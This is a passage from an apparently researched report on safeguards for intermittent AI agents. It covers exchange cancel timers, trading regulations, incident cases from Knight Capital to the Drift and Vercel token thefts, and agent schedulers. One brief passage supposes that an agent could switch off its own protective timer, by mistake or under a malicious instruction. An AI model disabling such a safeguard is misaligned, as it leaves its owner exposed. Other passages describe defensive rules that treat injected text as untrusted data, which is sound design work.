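These intervals suit a program that is always running. To keep the trading agent's orders open through a gap between runs, another program would have to renew the timer thousands of times. Kraken also advises traders to disable the timer before planned work on its trading engine. If they don't, the exchange cancels all their orders when the engine restarts. An agent that is off when the exchange announces the work can't follow that advice.

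Hyperliquid, another cryptocurrency exchange, lets traders set a time for the cancellation. *Schedule cancel*, a guide from the blockchain services company Chainstack, lists a minimum of five seconds ahead and no maximum. The trading agent could therefore end its midnight session by scheduling a cancellation for 12:30, then move it to 00:30 when it returned at noon. This is close to the missed-appointment mechanism that suits an intermittent agent. Each account can trigger the function ten times a day, which is more than enough for two sessions.

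Polymarket's *Set Auto-Cancel* describes a similar timer for the prediction-market company's derivatives exchange. The timer works only once, so orders placed after it has fired have no protection until the trader sets a new deadline. An agent session that started late, found its orders gone and replaced them would also have to set the timer again.

Cancelling every order can raise the risk on a holding by removing its stop order, and the exchanges' documents are often vague about whether stops are included. Orderly Network's *Cancel all after* states that its timer removes both ordinary and "algo" orders, which include stop orders on that network. BitMEX's timer cancels "all your orders", and BitMEX's *Why was my order canceled rejected* counts untriggered stops as open orders, though in a passage about forced liquidation. Kraken's and Hyperliquid's functions cancel all orders or all open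 orders, with no stated exception for stops.

Documents from Derive, a derivatives exchange, disagree about whether its cancel-on-disconnect function cancels trigger orders, which include stops. The guide *Cancel on Disconnect* states that it never does. Another version of the guide and the technical reference, *Enable or disable cancel on disconnect*, list trigger orders among those it cancels. An owner could find out by placing a very small stop order, breaking the connection and checking whether the order remains.

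| Exchange function | What sets it off | Does it remove a stop order? |
|---|---|---|
| CME Group, cancel-on-disconnect | A lost connection, but not a proper logout | Not if the stop is good-till-cancelled or good-till-date |
| TMX, cancel-on-disconnect | A lost connection | Not if the stop is good-till-cancelled or good-till-date |
| Cboe futures, cancel-on-disconnect | Two heartbeat intervals without a message | Depends on the order's duration and the trader's settings |
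| Kraken, countdown timer | No renewal in time | Apparently yes, since it cancels all orders |
| BitMEX, countdown timer | No renewal in time | Probably yes |
| Hyperliquid, scheduled cancellation | The chosen time arrives | Apparently yes, but the guide doesn't mention stops |
| Orderly Network, countdown timer | No renewal in time | Yes |
| Derive, cancel-on-disconnect | A lost connection | The documents disagree |

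None of these functions sells what the trader already owns. Chainstack's guide suggests using Hyperliquid's function to close positions automatically, but the function it describes only cancels orders. An expiry time on the trading agent's buy order would be simpler than any of the timers.

The documents show which functions exchanges offer, but not how reliably those functions work. The exchanges' guides give no failure rates, and CME Group provides its risk services only on a "best-efforts basis".

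### Legal duties to cancel orders

EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function*. Under technical standards the European Commission adopted in 2016, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explains that one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them, though the firm doesn't need a single button for all its systems.

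The option to cancel a subset would let a firm keep its protective orders. But someone has to decide to use a kill function, so it does nothing if an agent stops running at 3 a.m. and nobody notices. Other parts of the standards provide some protection during that time. Firms must have another way to manage open orders and positions when their systems are unavailable, and must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on.

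A firm must monitor trading in real time "during the hours it is sending orders to trading venues". Read literally, that would cover the trading agent for 20 minutes a day. The standards close much of this gap by separately requiring firms to run post-trade controls continuously, including checks on their exposure. Firms must also compare their own records with those of exchanges and brokers, which is the check an agent needs when it starts running again.

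Exchanges have a kill function too. EU rules on EUR-Lex require trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. Cancellation on request could help a firm whose agent has crashed while holding the only working connection, provided someone at the firm knows whom to call.

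These rules predate current AI agents, but regulators still apply them. ESMA (2026) also touches on the growing use of AI in a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading. The briefing is non-binding, as the law firm CMS notes in its summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, so the duties still come from the older rules.

The US approach is less specific. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers that have or provide direct access to a market to maintain controls on financial and other risks. FINRA's 2022 guidance, *Market Access Rule*, mentions kill switches as one control that a highly automated firm might use. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still devotes a section to the rule. According to a summary by the consultancy ACA Group, *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, firms should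 have financial limits that apply before each trade and should review trades afterwards for possible manipulation. In 2020, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission withdrew a detailed proposal on automated futures trading and adopted broader principles for exchanges instead.

Both sets of duties fall mainly on financial firms and exchanges. A private person whose AI agent trades through an ordinary account benefits from the broker's controls, but those controls protect the broker and the market first. They may allow a purchase that is disastrous for the owner if there are enough funds in the account to cover it.

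### What carries over to AI agents

The most transferable feature is a command that remains acceptable if no other command follows it. OpenAPS limits the rate and duration of each command, and a programmed rate takes over afterwards. An AI agent could similarly rent a machine with a maximum hourly price and a shutdown time that the cloud provider enforces. It could also prefer commands that are harmless to repeat. For example, sending "keep two machines running" five times by mistake has the same result as sending it once, whereas sending "start two more machines" five times would start ten.

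The main difficulty is the variety of things an AI agent can do. The original OpenAPS algorithm controls a single flow rate, and if it stops, the pump returns to a rate the patient's care team has already chosen. Spacecraft engineers can list the equipment on board and specify a safe mode before launch. A general-purpose agent might leave behind a rented machine, a promised refund and a half-finished negotiation. No single setting makes all three safe, and cancelling the negotiation could break the promise of a refund.

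Owners can recover some of the older systems' simplicity by limiting what may remain in force while the agent is not running. The trading agent could use its full range of tools during a session but leave behind only an expiring buy order and a stop order. For any other commitment, the owner would first have to decide how it ends if the agent never returns. This would make the agent somewhat less flexible, and it would not help with a promise the agent made by email during a session.

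The safety margin a system needs also depends on who can step in when it fails. A patient can eat sugar to counter a dosing error, and Voyager's engineers spent days working out how to reach a damaged receiver. The owner of a cheap agent that runs overnight may have neither the time nor the knowledge to fix a failure, so the agent's safeguards need wider margins than its low cost might suggest.

The older controllers also had less power over their own limits. An insulin pump ignores a command above its maximum rate, however often the program sends it. But on Kraken, the request that renews the timer can also switch it off when sent with a timeout of zero, so an agent that can renew this protection can also remove it, by mistake or because of a malicious instruction. The owner could prevent this by routing the requests through a small program that passes on renewals and rejects a timeout of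 zero.

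## Case reports: standing orders, missing bots and access that never expired

This section uses incident reports, rather than manuals and exchange guides, to show what some safeguards did when conditions changed. The six cases come from stock trading, cryptocurrency lending, business software and mobile networks. No intermittent AI agent caused the harm in any of them, although two involve tokens that AI products held. In each case, an arrangement stayed in force after an assumption behind it stopped being true, and the outcome depended on how the safeguard responded.

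### Stop orders on 24 August 2015

A stop order is a safeguard that stays in place while an investor isn't watching the market. CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016) describes stop orders as a defensive tool used mostly by people with day jobs. Anyone who left one in place before work on 24 August 2015 was assuming that, if the price fell, someone would buy at close to the trigger price.

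Buyers were scarce that morning. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces SEC figures showing that, in the first 15 minutes of trading, over a fifth of the shares in the S&P 500 index and over two fifths of those in the NASDAQ-100 fell to at least 10% below their previous closing price. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes a financial adviser whose stop orders, meant to limit losses to 15%, produced losses of 30%. This is one person's experience, and the SEC's figures describe share prices, so neither shows how many other investors sold as badly.

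The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2015) describes how the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled stop orders at the opening. If a share opened below the trigger of a sell stop, the order joined the opening trade as a market order. A sell stop at $85 in a share that opened at $75 would therefore sell at about $75. The trading agent's stop at $46 failed after a similar price jump.

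Trading halts, another safeguard, may have interfered with stop orders. InvestmentNews reports 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded funds and similar products. A halt prevents sales at panic prices, but an investor whose stop order has already triggered has to wait to sell until trading resumes, possibly at a still lower price.

Stop orders may also have deepened the fall. Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders* quotes Stacey Cunningham, then NYSE's chief operating officer, telling an SEC committee that market orders had risen sixfold in the first half-hour. Triggered stops were part of that increase, but the figure also includes market orders that people sent directly. Meanwhile, market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, were withdrawing. One investor can usually assume that selling 1,000 shares won't move the price much. That assumption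 fails when many people have left similar orders at similar prices, as it would for 100 trading agents with the same dead-man mechanism.

### The exchange removes the orders

In December 2015, NYSE filed a rule change to no longer accept stop orders or good-till-cancelled orders. It argued that stop orders can worsen volatility and lead to sales far from the quoted price. Removing good-till-cancelled orders would make brokers responsible for managing a client's order, instead of leaving it at the exchange until it executed. According to FA Magazine's *NYSE Eliminates Stop, GTC Orders*, a spokeswoman said many private investors used stop orders for protection without fully understanding the risks.

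The change probably gave those investors little protection. As NYSE's *Elimination of Stop and GTC order types* (2016) points out, brokers could still accept stop orders from clients. The broker's computer then waits for the trigger and sends the exchange a market order, which can sell at just as bad a price. The investor now also depends on that computer to detect the trigger.

NYSE announced that it would cancel all remaining stop and good-till-cancelled orders after the close on 26 February 2016, and told firms that wanted electronic notice of the cancellations to stay connected until 6 p.m. An agent whose session had ended at noon would have missed those notices, and its notes would still have listed its stop order as active. NYSE gave weeks of warning, but an agent that reads only prices and its own account would not have seen it. At its next session, the agent could have discovered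 the cancellation by requesting a list of open orders, but not by rereading its notes.

A share's price usually drops by about the amount of a dividend on the day it starts trading without the right to it. Under its rules, NYSE also adjusted good-till-cancelled buy orders and long-lasting sell stops that day so that an ordinary dividend would not trigger them. An agent that moves its orders to another venue needs to find out whether anyone there makes this adjustment. If not, a $46 stop could sell the holding because of a dividend.

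### Knight Capital and the code nobody had used since 2003

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. A setting in an incoming order, called a flag, could still activate it. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

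Leaving the code in place was safe only if nobody used the flag, or if Power Peg still worked properly when someone did. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the market had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012, Knight reused the old flag to activate a new function and began installing the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

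On 1 August 2012, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. With no working counter, the server kept sending orders after the market had filled the original customer orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million executions. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

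Knight had several safeguards, but none could stop the router. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions without their limits and lagged when trading was heavy. A restriction on order prices did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which is how these 212 orders had arrived. The router also lacked the kind of automatic shutdown that one Knight trading group already used for strategies that exceeded set limits on profit and loss.

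Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which left the old Power Peg code to respond to the flag on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is a common emergency response, but here the earlier version contained the fault.

A job queued by an agent can cause the same kind of confusion as Knight's reused flag. Such jobs often call a program by name, and if someone replaces that program while the agent is not running, the job will run code the agent never chose. Each version of the program should have its own name, and the job should record which version it expects, so that a mismatch stops the job.

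An earlier loss at Knight more closely resembles an intermittent agent resuming work. In October 2011, the firm ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with made-up data. When trading began on Monday, one desk's system was still using this data to offer prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Afterwards, Knight limited the system to market hours, made it stop offering prices after any trade, and added a data check to the recovery checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow, since Knight still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. The rule to stop after one trade is still useful for a returning agent, because an agent with out-of-date information can make only one bad trade before something has to confirm that it may continue.

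### MakerDAO's missing bidders

MakerDAO ran a lending system built from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Borrowers locked assets such as ether, Ethereum's currency, in a "vault" and received Dai, a digital coin meant to be worth one dollar. If the ether lost too much value, the system auctioned it to recover the Dai. Neither the borrower nor anyone at MakerDAO had to be present. The programs could start an auction, but they relied on bots called keepers, run by other people, to place bids. The design depended on enough keepers competing to push the price close to the ether's market value.

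Ether lost more than half its value within 36 hours on 12 and 13 March 2020. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that the fall triggered 4,447 auctions from around 1,200 vaults, while only about four keepers were active. The keeper run by MakerDAO's own foundation had technical problems and could not bid properly for several hours. Another ran out of Dai and stopped bidding for hours. The other two started bidding just above zero, and some of these bids won because nobody outbid them.

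The auctions fell about 5.4 million Dai short of the debts they were meant to cover. As designed, a second safeguard then created and sold new units of MKR, the token whose holders govern MakerDAO. By 29 March, it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai. This protected Dai by reducing the value of existing MKR, but it did not help the borrowers. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that some borrowers lost all their collateral and that MakerDAO later decided against compensation.

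The keepers' failures had common causes. The crash set off a rush of transactions that congested the network and made each one more expensive. This delayed keepers' bids, price updates and borrowers' attempts to add collateral within the hour they were allowed. Keepers also needed Dai, which became so scarce that it traded as high as $1.126. Ten times as many keepers would have provided less than ten times the protection if they had all depended on the same network and the same few sources of Dai. The conditions that triggered the auctions also kept bidders away, so a test on a calm day could not have revealed the problem.

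The Block partly blames the late price updates for what went wrong in the auctions. MakerDAO maintains that its price feeds worked properly and that the delay helped, because it gave borrowers time to rescue their vaults and keepers time to find Dai. The extra time would have helped a borrower who had Dai at hand, but not one whose transactions were stuck.

MakerDAO first changed the auction settings to suit what the blockchain could handle, and began accepting USDC, a coin tied to the dollar, as collateral. It then replaced the auction system. ChainSecurity's audit of the new code, *Liquidations 2.0*, covers three versions from January to March 2021. In the new auctions, the price starts high and falls until someone buys. A fair sale therefore needs one willing buyer instead of several rivals, but the price keeps falling if that buyer is late.

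A fixed minimum price would have prevented sales for almost nothing, but it would have left the system with unsold ether in a falling market. The trading agent faces the same choice between a stop order and a stop-limit order. An owner who relies on other people's bots to sell a holding should find out how many bots there are and what they all depend on.

### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, includes an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers used OAuth to connect it to Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. OAuth is a standard that lets one service act in another without the user's password. Drift kept the resulting tokens, including *refresh tokens*, which can be exchanged for new access tokens when old ones expire. This was safe as long as only Drift could use the tokens.

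An intruder broke that assumption in 2025. The investigation summaries in Salesloft's *Trust Center* trace the intrusion to March. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the thefts from Salesforce accounts. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, gives a detailed account.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
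|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder uses Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and later takes customers' tokens from Drift's cloud servers |
| 8 August | The first known thefts from Salesforce accounts begin |
| 12 August | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | The thief copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
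| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the thief also used tokens from Drift's email integration |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The permission they had given Drift earlier was enough to expose them in August, without any new mistake on their part.

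Shorter-lived access tokens alone would not have solved the problem. The thief left Cloudflare's account alone for nearly 48 hours between 14 and 16 August, long enough for many access tokens to expire, but could use the refresh tokens to get new ones. Like any standing delegation, a refresh token needs a second check on who is using it. According to Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, so customers could have refused Drift's tokens from anywhere else. Cloudflare now recommends such address restrictions.

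Cloudflare also began changing the secrets used by its connected services every week. The thief first logged in about four and a half days before copying the support cases, so a weekly change at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the two events. A thief who copied the data immediately would have needed only a few minutes, and a weekly change would probably have come too late.

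For connections it controlled centrally, Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens by changing its own keys. Some customers had instead connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed strings that work like passwords. Those customers had to revoke each key at the service that had issued it, and Salesloft could only advise them to do so.

The stolen data also included 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which the company found in the text of the support cases. Cloudflare saw no sign of misuse but replaced them all, because revoking Drift's access did not disable them. An agent that writes a password into its notes or a support ticket creates the same risk, since the password can still work after the token used to store it stops working.

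As a precaution, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main platform, although investigators had found no malicious activity there. Salesloft's AI agents kept running on the data they had last received from Salesforce. One that summarized possible deals, for example, stopped receiving changes recorded in Salesforce. Salesloft's staff helped reconcile the two sets of records before reconnecting each customer. An owner who revokes an agent's access in an emergency should expect to reconcile records afterwards, and should decide whether the agent may keep using old data in the meantime.

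### Vercel and Context.ai

In 2026, a similar chain of permissions led to a breach at Vercel, which hosts web applications for developers. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) traces the breach to Context.ai, a company whose platform uses AI to automate business tasks. A Vercel employee had used the platform and given it access to their Google Workspace account, which held their work email and documents.

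According to VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*, Context.ai says someone stole OAuth tokens belonging to users of an older product, AI Office Suite, and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. The security company Trend Micro dates the start to about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai. The intruder took over the employee's account and used it to get into Vercel's internal systems. Vega, a security vendor, notes in its brief *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026) that the intruder needed no new consent because the existing permission was enough.

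The last safeguard protected only data that someone had labelled. Vercel stores environment variables, which are settings for its customers' applications and can include passwords and keys for other services. It encrypted them in storage, which protects against someone who steals the disk. But the intruder was using a legitimate account, and the system decrypted any variable that nobody had marked as sensitive. Treating every variable as sensitive unless someone marked it otherwise would have been safer, because people forget labels. They can forget Deribit's cancel-on-disconnect tags in the same way.

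Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April 2026. In a bulletin passage quoted on the discussion page *Vercel April 2026 security incident*, the company warned that the theft from Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations. Vercel (2026) reports that further checks found a small number of additional customer accounts compromised in the incident, and a few others whose compromise seemed to have a different cause. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

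In both breaches, the data's owner could not see where the permission was stored or how well it was protected. When a company stops using an AI product, or the supplier stops developing it, someone has to withdraw the permission at the service that granted it.

### The certificate that expired

An expiry date would have limited the damage in the Drift and Vercel cases, but an expiry date caused the mobile network outage of 6 December 2018. Ericsson, which supplies equipment to mobile operators, had built a security certificate into software that manages phones' data connections. A certificate is a digital document that lets one system verify another, and it is valid only until a set date. To avoid an outage, someone had to replace the certificate or the software before then.

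According to Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), the main cause of the network failures was an expired certificate in two versions of its software. The software failed although nothing had changed except the date. Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the UK's communications regulator, puts the expiry at 4:30 a.m. The failure affected all 25 million direct customers of the operator O2. In Japan, SoftBank detected the same failure at 1:39 p.m. local time, nine minutes after the UK expiry. Its *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) cites Ericsson as reporting simultaneous failures at operators in 11 countries.

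The certificate worked like a lease, but without the notice and chance to renew that a leaseholder should get. Nobody had told O2 that the software had a built-in certificate or that the certificate could stop it working. Every copy had the same expiry date, so backup equipment running the same version could not help. At SoftBank, the software failed in all the Ericsson packet-switching machines at both its Tokyo and Osaka centres.

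O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes but took around 12 hours to find a fix, and the outage lasted almost 23 hours. SoftBank restored service in under four and a half hours by going back to an older version of the software. Reverting had spread the fault at Knight, but it solved the problem at SoftBank because the older version still worked. An owner who plans to restore an agent's previous settings in an emergency should therefore test those settings beforehand and check that their certificates and tokens are still valid.

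When SoftBank's 4G network failed, traffic moved to its 3G network, which then had trouble handling the extra load. O2 brought its services back in stages to avoid overloading the network. Agents that have all lost access may likewise overload a service if they reconnect at the same moment.

Ofcom found that O2 had not broken its legal duties. O2 had tested the software, but its tests were not designed to find this kind of error, and Ofcom concluded that O2 could not feasibly have done more beforehand. Ericsson could more easily have found the fault, for example by running the software with its clock set a few years ahead. Ofcom now asks operators how they manage certificates and their expiry.

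The trading agent's 30-day standing delegation could cause a smaller version of this outage. If the owner forgets to renew it, the agent will start a session unable to trade or replace its stop order. The program that issues the session permissions has the expiry date, so it can warn the owner a week in advance. Someone with many agents can also give their delegations different expiry dates, so that one forgotten renewal stops only one agent.

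### Safeguards that work without a report

Regulators and companies rarely report on safeguards that worked, such as a stop order that sold near its trigger price or a certificate that an engineer renewed on time. The cases above therefore can't show how often such safeguards fail. If 100 stop orders sold badly in a year, the failure rate would be 10% out of 1,000 triggered orders but 0.01% out of a million. The cases also can't show whether permissions that expire cause more harm overall than permissions that don't, because successful renewals and unused old tokens both go unrecorded.

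Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's 97 emails stand out now because investigators know what followed, but people who receive many routine error messages have good reason to ignore most of them. Anyone proposing to turn every such message into an alarm would also have to count the false alarms.

Companies that remove access before it can be misused are occasionally reported. After the Drift breach, the security company Sophos (2025) told customers that its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, so attackers had no Drift connection to exploit there when the thefts began four months later. This clean-up became known only because the breach prompted customers to ask.

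Blockchains offer a better record, because they store successful auctions as well as failed ones. Kjaeer (2021) used this kind of data in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* and found that MakerDAO's process for selling collateral worked well most of the time but had difficulties under stress. The owner of an intermittent agent could keep a similar record by logging every lapsed order, expired token and dead-man activation, including the uneventful ones. A log from a year of calm markets would still reveal little about how the safeguards would perform on a day like 12 March 2020.

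## Deployed AI agents: what persists between scheduled runs

Scheduled AI agents are now ordinary consumer products, and setting one up takes little more than a prompt and a start time. The owner's choice of product determines whether the schedule ever ends, whose credentials the agent uses and what happens after a missed session. Company documentation explains many of these rules, but it describes how a scheduler should work and gives no failure rates. Evidence of what agents leave behind in practice comes from a few reported incidents and a study of stored approvals.

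### Schedules and when they end

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three schedulers. A cloud task (formerly a "routine") runs a saved prompt on Anthropic's servers or a company's own, even when the user's computer is off. A local task runs in the desktop app on the user's computer. The `/loop` command repeats a prompt while Claude Code stays open. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people can run on their own machines and contact through chat apps. According to OpenClaw, its scheduler is part of a background program called the Gateway.

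| Scheduler | Where the job runs | When a repeating job ends | Missed runs | Credentials | Can the user see a quiet run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud task | Anthropic's or the company's servers | No fixed end | Skips them while GitHub access is missing | The user's GitHub identity and connected services | Yes, in the run history |
| Claude Code local task | The user's computer, with the app open | No fixed end | One catch-up run | The user's local tools and connected services | Yes, in the run history |
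| Claude Code `/loop` | The user's computer, with Claude Code open | After seven days | Skips them | Those of the open conversation | Yes, in that conversation |
| OpenClaw scheduled check | The Gateway | When the owner removes it | Some catch-up after a restart | Those the owner gave the assistant | Not as a message, but the run history remains |

A `/loop` job runs one last time seven days after its creation and then deletes itself, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. CodeBuddy Code, another coding agent, clears repeating jobs after three days, according to CodeBuddy's *Scheduled Tasks*. Both limits act as leases on the schedule but don't cover what earlier runs left behind. If the trading agent ran on a `/loop` schedule, its sessions would stop after a week, but a good-till-cancelled buy order would stay open with no session left to check it. Someone would also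 have to take over any protective orders before the last session.

Users of `/loop` can also let the model choose how long to wait between runs, from one minute to one hour. The one-hour maximum prevents waits like the news-digest agent's three-week sleep. If a run ends without scheduling the next one or stopping the loop, Claude Code schedules a single fallback run about 20 minutes later. If the fallback run doesn't schedule another either, the loop ends, so the job needs an outside check if anything depends on it.

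Pressing Ctrl+C twice exits a background Claude Code session but doesn't stop a waiting loop, so its next run still starts on time. To stop the loop, the user has to press Esc before exiting. Deleting a local task leaves the folder with its instructions on disk until the user deletes that too, according to Anthropic.

A returning agent can also expect something to be running when it isn't. If a user closes Claude Code and later resumes the conversation, Claude Code restores most unexpired scheduled jobs but doesn't restart background commands or monitors. If the trading agent had started a small background program to follow the price, the resumed conversation would still contain the message that the program was running. The agent should check that the process is running before relying on it.

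### Acting as the user while the user is away

A Claude Code cloud task acts under its owner's name. Its code changes carry the owner's GitHub identity, and its Slack messages come from the owner's account. By default, a new task can read from and write to every service the owner has connected. Anthropic recommends removing the services a task doesn't need, but if the owner forgets, a nightly job keeps access to a chat account or issue tracker that was connected only for daytime work.

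Some limits hold even if the owner forgets. According to Anthropic, scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, can use connected services but not the personal finance accounts a user has linked. In Claude Code, a saved prompt can't count as consent to an action during a run, so an owner who writes "I approve any payment" in the instructions hasn't approved the payments that come up weeks later.

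There may be nobody present to approve an agent's actions during a scheduled run. Cloud runs normally start in "auto mode", in which a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. A run still stops for certain actions, or after repeated blocks, and waits until someone answers. An older version of Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop* listed cloud tasks as having no permission prompts, so this is a recent change or clarification. If a run stops at 3 a.m. and gets its answer at 9 a.m., everything it read before stopping is at least six hours old. This rarely matters for a code review, but a trading session should fetch the price and open orders again after the wait.

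Other programs can start a cloud task by sending a request with a token. Each token can only start one specific task, but that task has all the access its owner gave it. Anthropic labels any text sent with the request as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. The owner can replace the token, which disables the old one immediately.

An expired credential can stop a whole job. If a cloud task's GitHub connection has lapsed when a run is due, the task skips runs until the owner reconnects. After 72 hours it switches itself off, and the owner then has to turn it back on as well as reconnect. An owner whose connection lapsed on Friday evening might reconnect on Tuesday and wrongly assume the job has resumed. Stopping suits a job that changes code. But if a job stores its notes on GitHub and also checks for forgotten rented machines,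 the lapse stops both functions, even though only the notes need GitHub. The machine check should be a separate job that doesn't depend on GitHub.

### Skip, run once or run all

After an outage, a scheduler can skip the runs it missed, start one run in place of all of them, or start every one. Suppose the trading agent's owner adds a job that buys 100 units every noon and midnight. The scheduler fails at 06:00 on Monday and recovers at 06:00 on Wednesday, missing four runs. The table also includes a job that tops up the holding to 1,000 units. The holding is at 900 units when the scheduler recovers.

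| Policy | "Buy 100 units" | "Top up to 1,000 units" | "Check the stop order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | Buys nothing until noon | Buys nothing until noon | Leaves it unchecked until noon |
| Run once | Buys 100 at 06:00 | Buys 100 at 06:00 | Checks it at 06:00 |
| Run all | Buys 400 at about 06:00 | Buys 100 if each run waits for the last, but up to 400 if all start together | Checks it four times |

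Running every missed job works when each run covers its own period, as with a daily report. With purchases, it turns four small orders meant to be spread over two days into a large position bought at one price. The top-up job is usually safe to repeat, unless four runs all read a holding of 900 before any of them buys. Skipping missed jobs avoids the unwanted purchases but leaves the stop order unchecked for another six hours. The owner should therefore skip missed purchases and run missed protective checks once, as soon as possible.

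Products often apply one rule for missed runs to all jobs. For local tasks, Claude Code looks back seven days when the app starts or the computer wakes, starts one catch-up run for the latest missed time and discards the rest. Snowflake's coding agent, Cortex Code, also catches up on only the most recent missed run, according to Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks*. CodeBuddy Code and Claude Code's `/loop` skip missed runs. A one-time `/loop` reminder that comes due while Claude Code is closed is lost, because the program does not restore it.

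Event triggers can behave more like the third policy. When someone updates a code proposal twice, a cloud task triggered by updates starts two independent sessions. A burst of events can therefore start many sessions at once, until the account reaches an hourly limit and Anthropic drops the remaining events. An agent that handles orders this way could first act too often and then miss something important. A periodic run that compares the account with the list of events would catch both errors.

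A catch-up run may also start at the wrong time. Anthropic warns that a 9 a.m. task can run at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day, and suggests adding a rule to the prompt, such as skipping the work after 5 p.m. The agent is running by then and can follow the rule, but it may still misapply it. For purchases, a program between the agent and the exchange could refuse any order from a session that started more than an hour late.

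Crashes midway through a run raise a related problem. If a session buys 100 units and crashes before it places a stop order or records the purchase, the restarted session may buy another 100. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes how Hermes Agent, the company's agent software, limits each scheduled run to at most one start. The scheduler moves the job's next start time forward before it begins the run, so a crash can't make the same run start again after every restart. This prevents the second purchase, but the first still has no stop order. The next session has to query the exchange to find the 100 units, since the crashed session left no record of them.

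Hermes Agent also logs a reason for every run it skips, as do Claude Code's local tasks. One of the reasons Claude Code lists is that the previous run was still in progress. This entry shows that the scheduler prevented two sessions from overlapping. If it appears often, the sessions are taking longer than the owner planned.

### OpenClaw's wake-up and the suppressed reply

OpenClaw is the best-known agent product that uses "heartbeat" to mean a scheduled wake-up. In January 2026, its *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) gave a default interval of 30 minutes. At each wake-up, the Gateway sent the model a short prompt telling it to read HEARTBEAT.md, if the file existed, and consider outstanding tasks. The prompt also suggested checking on the user sometimes during the day. Owners could change the interval or set it to zero to turn off the wake-ups.

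The model was supposed to reply with only HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. According to OpenClaw, the software removed this word from the start or end of a reply and discarded the reply if no more than 30 characters remained. If the model had replied "HEARTBEAT_OK Stop order missing", the owner would never have received the warning, because it is only 18 characters long. A model that follows its instructions would leave out HEARTBEAT_OK when something is wrong, but a safeguard shouldn't depend on the model choosing the correct format. It would be safer to discard only replies that exactly match HEARTBEAT_OK, though the owner would then receive a few unnecessary messages.

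In the current version, the wake-up is now an ordinary scheduled job that the owner can edit or delete, and it reads a checklist that OpenClaw calls the "scratch". The default interval is still 30 minutes. The documentation includes an example prompt with the instruction to answer NO_REPLY when there is nothing to report. OpenClaw skips the run if the checklist is empty, but not if it is missing. The job also waits until the agent is idle, so a long task in the main conversation can delay a check.

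OpenClaw creates this job only once. If the owner deletes it, a restart or a change of settings won't bring it back. This keeps deliberate deletions in place, but an accidental deletion also lasts until someone notices. The weekly reset suggested by Voyager 2's experience would restore the job, but the owner would need a way to mark a deliberate deletion so that the reset didn't undo it.

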